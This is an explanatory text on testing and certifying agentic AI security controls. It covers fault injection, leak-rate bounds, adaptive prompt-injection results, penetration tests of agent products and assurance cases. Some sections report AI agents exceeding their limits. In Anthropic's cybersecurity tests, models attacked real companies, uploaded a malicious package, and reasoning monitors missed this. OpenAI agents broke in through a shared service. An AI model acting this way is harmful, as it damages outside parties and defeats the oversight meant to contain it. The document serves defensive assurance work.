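Testing an attack on the undefended system also shows whether it works at all. One of Singh and Srinivasa's attacks, a simple attempt to change a protected file, never succeeded even without controls, so its failure with the controls in place was no evidence that the controls worked.

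### Breaking one control at a time

The tester should next find out what happens when a control fails. Engineers test this with fault injection, deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how it responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the method's use on live services to Netflix and applies it to AI agents.

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) requires a system to detect the fault, respond appropriately and still produce an output that meets its contracts. For the coding agent, a safe stop is also acceptable. For example, the gate should release nothing if the log cannot store a decision. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines the drawbacks of such a rule.

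The design of the coding agent predicts the following results, which the tester can check one by one:

| Fault | Secrecy of the real key | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Another program gets the agent's credential | Holds | Holds, if the gate also checks the software measurement |
| Somebody alters the harness after its measurement | Holds | Can fail until the next measurement |
| The gate stops | Holds | Holds; no report leaves |
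| The gate's rules now allow everything | Holds | Can fail |
| The log's disk is full | Holds | Holds; the gate releases nothing |
| The log confirms entries without storing them | Holds | Can fail, because the gate may accept a used number again |
| The monitor raises no alerts | Holds | Holds, but nobody learns of other faults |
| The agent's machine gets a direct route to the internet | Holds | Can fail |
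| Somebody leaves the real key in the repository | Can fail | Holds |

Secrecy is much more robust than Match here because it depends on the agent never having the key. Match depends on the gate, the log, the measurement and the isolation, so the company has to protect all four.

Breaking one control at a time will not reveal every weakness. The nine faults can combine in 36 pairs, and one cause may produce several at once. The tester should therefore also break what the controls share, such as an administrator account or the package service.

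Some faults are present before testing begins. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a company's agent system in which 67 checks had silently executed empty strings for months. The paper's remedy is to plant violations and see whether the checks catch them. Checks that do run can also be inconclusive. The scanner in one of Singh and Srinivasa's studies recorded no errors, but about 12 per cent of its 29,868 assessments came back as "unknown".

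### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the system leaks with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

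| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The second row shows the bound for Pandey and colleagues' 80 clean trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

An agent that runs more often needs a lower bound. At 1 leak in 10,000 runs, an agent that writes a weekly report would leak about once in two centuries. A company that runs 1,000 such jobs a day would have a leak about every ten days.

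A single leak during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the company then repairs the flaw, it cannot discard the leak and keep the clean runs, because those runs tested the old system.

### When the bound does not apply

The formula describes attacks drawn at random from the same source as the test attacks, but a real attacker tries many variations and keeps the ones that work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that an automated attacker revised after each attempt. On one small model, revising the attacks raised their average success rate against a set of defences from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) found that none of 12 published defences withstood strong adaptive attacks. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every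 scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

The result also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66 per cent at the largest query budget. A test report should therefore state the query budget next to the failure rate.

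An attack can fail because the attacker was poor. *RAISED* (2026) ran a tool that improves attacks by trial and error, but the tool got no signal about which attempts came closer to success. The paper rightly did not count the tool's failure as evidence of robustness.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much stronger clean record, from tests in which an AI attacker learned from each response over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter in ordinary program code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The formula's bound of 1 in 5,000 does not apply here, because each attack built on earlier ones. The record is good evidence that the filter can resist this attacker, but we can't use it to estimate the leak rate against an attacker who uses an encoding this one never tried.

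Few researchers have tested gates like the coding agent's this way. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. It used a single attack template, and the defence held. The test fell short of the protocol behind it, which calls for an attacker who knows the policy, forges labels about where data came from, deceives the people who approve requests and learns from refusals.

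Runs can also depend on one another without an attacker. Singh and Srinivasa's larger study had 36 attack runs per set-up, made up of 18 tasks run twice. If both runs of a task always had the same outcome, a clean record would count as only 18 runs, and the bound would be 15 per cent instead of 8. Runs that share a service can depend on one another even more, as happened when OpenAI's agents passed on what they had learned.

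The bound applies only to the system that was tested, so the tester has to start counting again if the model has a new version or a rule in the gate changes. A supplier may change a model's weights but keep its name, so Singh and Srinivasa recorded the digest of the loaded model after each call. A company that uses a hosted model usually cannot do this.

### What proof and model checking add

A proof covers every run that its assumptions allow, however many there are, including those an attacker would choose. Model checking gives similar coverage of a simplified model of the system. A program explores all the model's possible behaviours, usually up to some limit on their length.

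Model checking is especially useful for finding bugs that depend on rare timing. Suppose the gate checks that a decision number is unused, then records it in a separate step. If two requests with the same number arrive at the same moment, both may pass the check before the gate records either. Thousands of test runs might never produce this order of events, but a model checker would try it along with all the others.

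Pandey and colleagues built a model checker for agent policies. Given a description of the tools, the policy and what a monitor can observe, it returns a smallest example of permitted behaviour that breaks the policy without the monitor detecting it. It also identifies what the monitor would have to observe to detect the violation. The team checked its answers against an exhaustive search.

Neither a proof nor a model checker can show that the company's machines match the model. The three-step argument for the coding agent assumes that the only route out leads to the gate, so somebody has to try to get out by other routes. Testing is much better at finding a forgotten network connection than at showing that the leak rate is as low as one in a million.

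### What penetration testers found

Penetration testers look for ways into a system and do not estimate how often attacks succeed. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues report two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on commercial agent products in 2025.

One product was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs on GitHub. The testers had its code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and they worked on an isolated copy. They considered two attackers: an outsider who can only view code and report bugs, and an insider who can also change the code. For the other product, which lets users build and publish their own agents, the attacker was an ordinary user.

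In both products, the testers managed to run their own commands on the machines that hosted the agents. The controls failed in ways that resemble the coding agent's Friday:

- The bug-fixing assistant relied on a developer's approval, but attackers could hide instructions in text that the developer's screen did not display.
- Its list of permitted commands included some that could start other, forbidden commands.
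- Both products isolated the agent's machine poorly, and the machine could make connections to the outside.
- Existing monitoring did not flag the activity, because it came from a trusted internal service.

The developers had assumed that infrastructure secure enough for ordinary applications would also be secure enough for agents. Each control had a gap that another was supposed to cover, but nobody had tested whether it did.

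Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had many layers of defence, but its main session ran outside a sandbox by default, with the user's own permissions. Its developers listed formal verification among the defences but had withdrawn the files, so outsiders could not check the claim.

Other tests in 2026 covered more systems. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tested six data-analysis agents, two of them commercial, with 14 attack techniques based on eight kinds of vulnerability. It grades each attack's effect by how far the effect spreads, for example whether it stays inside the agent's sandbox. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) lists eleven failures from a study called *Agents of Chaos*, including cases where agents disclosed sensitive information or obeyed people other than their owner.

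### Approved changes that break the property together

Even a thorough test describes the system only as it was on the day it was tested. Suppose that in January the company lets the coding agent read build logs to explain failed builds. In April, another team gets permission to print all settings in those logs to help find errors. The settings include the real database key, so the agent can now read it. Both changes were reasonable, and neither affected the agent's credential, the gate or the model, but the "No influence" property no longer holds.

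Campbell (2026), in *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure*, calls this compositional drift and proposes a two-stage check. The first stage compares the agent's current tools, data sources and permissions with a signed list of what the company originally approved. The second works out everything the agent can now do by combining them. If that includes anything that none of the individual approvals allowed, the company has to authorise the agent again. Campbell does not test the framework in an experiment, and the second stage would be demanding in practice. To catch the April change, it would have to take into account that build logs contain settings, which no list of the agent's permissions would mention.

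Continuous tests can catch such changes without predicting them. An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times, and the company can test the coding agent's invariants after every change and once a night:

- From the agent's machine, a test program tries to reach an outside server directly, through name lookups and through the package service. Every attempt must fail.
- Another program searches everything the agent can read for the stand-in for the real key. It must find nothing.
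- The tracking service's receipts must match the gate's decisions.
- The tester submits a report without an approval. The gate must refuse it.

The search would have failed on the first night after the April change. The key would still have been exposed for up to a day, so a nightly test cannot replace reviewing the changes. The company also has to plant a violation occasionally to check that the tests catch it, because otherwise they may be running on empty strings without anyone noticing.

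### When the test environment is not what it claims to be

A tester who gives an agent hostile instructions needs a safe test environment, and the safety of that environment also depends on assumptions. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, a misconfiguration had connected the machines to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew.

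Four models attacked real targets, in seven runs altogether:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
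- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

The exercise assumed that the machines had no route to the internet. In the contract table, the entry for what made this true should have been "Nothing". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the supply chain for evaluations as a problem, because the same partner had built all four tests. A vendor that serves several laboratories can cause failures in all of them.

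Trying to open a connection from inside the environment before each test would have taken much less work than finding the incidents afterwards. Anthropic's first review used an AI system to search 141,006 runs but missed the January incident. A second review covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

The models' own accounts were unreliable too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, partly because the models had repeatedly written that the systems were simulated. In September, it revised this view, concluding that the models had misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly. It also tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.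 A record of which outside servers the model had contacted would not have depended on the model's reasoning.

Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a real simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result means for real systems. Because an agent may behave differently when it suspects a test, the same caution applies to any measured rate at which it follows hostile instructions, whereas the gate's refusal of an unapproved report does not depend on what the agent suspects.

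Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to let the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should tell the model not to access the internet instead of claiming that it has no access. A monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes turning the mistake into a test. The testers tell the agent that it is offline but let it reach a decoy network that they control. The agent passes if it notices the contradiction, stops and reports it. No route may lead to a public system outside the testers' control.

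For the coding agent, the attacker's address in the hostile notes must therefore lead to the tester's own server. Before each run, the tester should list every address that the agent's machine can reach and compare it with the declared list. The run should start only if the two lists match. The tester should include the measured list with the results so that anyone who repeats the test can confirm they have the same environment.

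## Outside assessors and certification of combined systems

Few customers could run such tests themselves, because companies rarely let customers examine their systems. Customers usually rely on an outside assessor or on security certificates. The coding agent's owner might show them one certificate for the gate, another for the log and a third for the server. Governments have certified computer products since the 1980s, and they soon had to decide how far to trust such a set of certificates.

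### Rating a network of rated computers

In 1985, the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating single computers, from D for minimal protection to A1 for a verified design. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) extended these criteria to networks. The Center warned that making every component meet a requirement is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the network to meet it.

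A network can fail a requirement that each of its computers meets. Suppose two computers must attach a correct secrecy label to all the data they send, and both pass. If they write their labels in different codes, the receiving computer may misread them, and the network fails the requirement. A network can also meet the requirement with computers that cannot handle labels at all, if each holds data of a single secrecy level and trusted devices between them keep the levels apart.

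The Center therefore required a security design for the whole network before anyone evaluated a component. The design divided the network's policy among the components, and the network's sponsor had to show that the components together enforced the full policy. Two components of the same kind, such as two that controlled access, could then receive a joint rating equal to the lower of their individual ratings.

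That joint rating required two access-control components to pass on users' identities in the same form, with enough detail for the network's policy. If the policy distinguished between individual users, the form could not merge them all into one network identity. The coding agent's account, which a dozen developers share, would have failed for the same reason.

### The cascading problem

Some networks have no common design because different organisations run the parts. The National Computer Security Center set a rule for which data neighbouring systems in such networks may exchange, and explained why a network could be unsafe even if every system obeyed the rule.

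Suppose system A holds top secret and secret data, and all its users have at least secret clearance. System B holds secret and confidential data, and its users need only confidential clearance. The two systems exchange secret data, as the rule permits. An attacker could then proceed as follows:

1. Defeat A's protection and relabel a top secret file as secret.
2. Send the file to B.
3. Defeat B's protection and relabel the file as confidential.

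A user with the lowest clearance can now read a top secret file. The authorities had accepted each system because its failure would expose data to people only one level too low. Connecting the systems lets data fall two levels, a risk the authorities did not consider in either approval.

Under the Center's quick test, a network has no cascading problem if, for any two systems, either their ranges of secrecy levels do not overlap or one range contains the other. A and B fail because their ranges overlap at the secret level but neither contains the other. A more precise test examines every path by which data could reach someone without the necessary clearance. A network passes if, on each path, an attacker would have to defeat at least one system rated high enough for the entire drop from the data's secrecy level to that person's clearance. Raising either A or B to the second-highest rating,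 B3, would be enough to pass this test.

The April change to the coding agent's build logs created a similar path. Restricted settings could pass through internal logs to an outside service, and the company had approved each step separately.

The Center also let assessors ignore a cascade if coordinated attacks on both systems seemed unlikely, for instance because the systems shared no software or users. Two agents built on the same language model would be unlikely to qualify for this exception.

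### What the Common Criteria let an assessor reuse

Today's main standard for certifying security products is the Common Criteria (2022), which governments maintain together under an agreement on recognising certificates. The developer writes down what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions, and an evaluator checks these claims. (The composition rules below date from 2022. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a newer edition of the part that defines ready-made packages of requirements.)

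The standard describes three ways to combine products, but provides evaluation methods for only one of them:

| Arrangement | Example in the coding agent's system | Evaluation method |
|---|---|---|
| Layered: one product runs on top of another | The gate's software on its operating system | Yes |
| Network: two products communicate over a channel | The agent's machine and the gate | None |
| Embedded: one product is a part of another | A software library inside the harness | None |

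Most of the connections that matter for the coding agent are of the network kind. The Common Criteria list the possible problems with such connections: the products' security functions may be incompatible, one product's assumptions about the other may be false, and the combination may have side effects, such as a hidden channel that leaks cryptographic keys.

An evaluator can assess layered products in one of two ways. In a *composed* evaluation, the evaluator examines how two separately evaluated products interact. In a *composite* evaluation, the evaluator starts from a lower layer that has already passed and examines the upper layer and the finished product together. Composite evaluation is typically used for smartcards, where a manufacturer has a chip evaluated once and many developers then build cards on it.

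The evaluator of a smartcard can reuse a good deal of what is known about the chip, but always has to do new work as well:

| Evidence about the chip that the evaluator can reuse | New work on the finished card |
|---|---|
| Its security claims and assumptions | Check that they are consistent with the claims for the card |
| Its security instructions for developers | Check that the card's software follows them |
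| Records of the evaluated version and its settings | Check that the card contains this version with these settings |
| Results of functional tests | Test the functions of the finished card |
| Attacks tried and weaknesses that remain | Look for new weaknesses and attack the finished card |

The reused evidence also expires. If attack methods have improved greatly since the chip's evaluation, the certifying authority can ask for a new assessment of the chip.

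This extra work is necessary because a certificate covers one product under stated assumptions, and the evaluator did not check whether products later combined with it would make those assumptions true. Part 5 of the Common Criteria says that building one product on another certified product gives no formal assurance about how the two interact, or about weaknesses that the combination introduces. If the coding agent's gate had a strong certificate that assumed every delivery passes through the gate, the company would still have to prove that assumption for its own network.

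A composed evaluation also cannot certify resistance to attackers above "Enhanced-Basic" ability, two grades below the top, even if both products are certified against much stronger attackers. This is because the evaluator receives only limited information about the lower product's design and so cannot search as thoroughly for weaknesses. A composite evaluation has no such limit, because the chip's evaluator passes on a special report about the attacks and tests. So what an assessor can claim about the whole depends on how much the makers of the parts disclose.

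### An assurance case for the coding agent

Because there is no standard method for the agent's kind of system, the company has to make its own argument that the combined controls provide the guarantee. It can do this in an assurance case, a document that states a claim about a system, gives the evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Engineers have long written assurance cases for the safety of railways and aircraft.

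For the redesigned coding agent, the main claim could be that Match and No influence both hold: every delivery has its own approval, and nothing that outsiders receive depends on the real key. The case would then need at least these supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Each control passed its own test | Certificates and test reports |
| 2. Every delivery passes through the gate | Failed attempts to get out by other routes |
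| 3. Nothing that the agent, the approver or the gate uses depends on the real key | Review of the design, searches for the key, paired runs |
| 4. The controls' other assumptions are true in this installation | The contract table, with a test for each entry |
| 5. No shared service or account can defeat several controls | Tests that break the shared parts |
| 6. The running system is the one the assessor examined | Attestation, and new tests after every change |

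Claim 1 alone does not establish that the system is secure. On the Friday of the leak, claim 1 was true and the key still left the company, so more certificates of the same kind could not have justified that conclusion. Claims 2 to 6 can justify it for the redesigned system because they supply the premises of the three-step argument.

Writing the case in this form also shows which claims a new finding would affect. If an assessor finds that the agent's package service can reach the internet, claim 2 is false and claim 5 is doubtful. The main claim then loses its support, although every certificate is still valid.

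An assurance case can also mislead, because the people who write it want to reach its conclusion and choose the evidence, and a tidy table can make a weak argument look complete. An outside assessor should therefore spend most of the time looking for evidence against each claim. The customer must also agree that the main claim is the right one, because an assessor can confirm Match and No influence without checking whether the reports reveal something else the customer cares about.

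### What NIST and the EU ask for

Few official requirements for AI systems come close to asking for such a case:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Controls, and evidence that each one works |
| NIST's project on agent identity and authorisation | Nothing binding; it explores controls |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | A control that produces evidence, namely automatic logs |
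| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A property of the whole AI system, in general terms |

NIST proposed the overlays in an August 2025 concept paper, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use, and the proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue lists the reference monitor as a control, with Anderson's three requirements, and comes with procedures for assessing each control. But a company could implement every control it selected, pass every assessment and still have a system like the one that leaked on Friday.

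NIST's project on agent identity is still at the concept paper stage. The paper's question about binding an agent's actions to a human authorisation is close to what Match requires. No single control can provide that binding, so a good answer would have to cover the links between identity, approval and logging.

The EU AI Act applies Articles 12 and 15 only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. An agent that writes status reports would probably not qualify. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks. The article itself does not require the log to be complete or protected against alteration.

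Article 15 goes further by requiring a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand errors from its interaction with other systems, and attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour. The contributor who planted the build notes was such an outsider, so a leak like Friday's would be relevant evidence under this article. But a tester can't derive a pass condition from the word "appropriate", so technical standards or the company would have to supply one.

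The Act also allows certificates from recognised EU cybersecurity schemes to count towards Article 15, but only as far as they cover its requirements. A provider with a certificate for one component would therefore still have to show that the rest of the system complies. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the Act lets the provider assess compliance itself.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

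These requirements fit best when one organisation runs the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from one where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and from one where agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the latter two, failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. An assessor invited by one company has the same limitation, since the company can let the assessor inspect its own gate and logs but not the tracking service's servers. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity and the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the missing foundations.

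### Six days at OpenAI

Without a legal duty, outside access depends on what a company agrees to. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face incident is an unusually well-documented example, because the investigators published their terms.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
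| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, over dates that OpenAI set |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| People | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The extra visits improved the results considerably. OpenAI had chosen the initial set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set and came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their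 set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board in the period. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the set contained only a little over 90 per cent of what agents did there. An assessor who receives data from the company under assessment should always try to run this kind of check.

The public report disclosed its redactions. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, though readers have to trust METR on this.

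The scope was a more serious limit. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The outside investigation is good evidence about what the agents did and why. In an assurance case for OpenAI's repaired systems, it could help assessors choose which claims to test, but it could not show that the repairs work, because it did not cover them.

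An assessor that takes no payment has one less motive to write a favourable report, but others remain. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. Its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The problem will recur wherever the company being assessed can refuse future assessments.

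### How much an assessor should see

The strongest reason for deeper access is that combined systems often fail in places that no one thought to include in the assessment. OpenAI's agents exploited a package service shared by all the runs. An assessor whose terms covered only the sandbox or only the monitor could have given that component a good report. The Common Criteria's ceiling on composed evaluations reflects the same concern, that an assessor with little design information should make only modest claims.

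Companies also have good reasons to limit outside assessors' access. Transcripts of a real attack may contain working exploits, passwords and the names of other victims, and every copy could be stolen. Training details are valuable to competitors. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either, which was a sensible precaution because the model had just taken part in a break-in.

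These reasons justify restrictions on where an assessor reads the data and what the assessor publishes. They are much weaker reasons to let the company choose the questions or the sample. The smartcard industry has long made this distinction. Under the Common Criteria, the chip's evaluator writes a full report, which may contain trade secrets, and a shorter one for the card's evaluator. The chip's developer controls who receives the shorter report and has it sent securely, in marked copies. But the developer cannot leave out the embarrassing parts, because the certifying authority must confirm that the shorter report is consistent with the full one and sufficient for its purpose.

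An AI company could accept similar terms. The assessor would work on the company's premises, choose which runs and shared services to examine, and give the company a complete confidential report. The public would receive a shorter version, and a third party independent of both the assessor and the company would confirm that the two reports match. The OpenAI investigation had a private report and a public one, but no such third party appears in its published terms.
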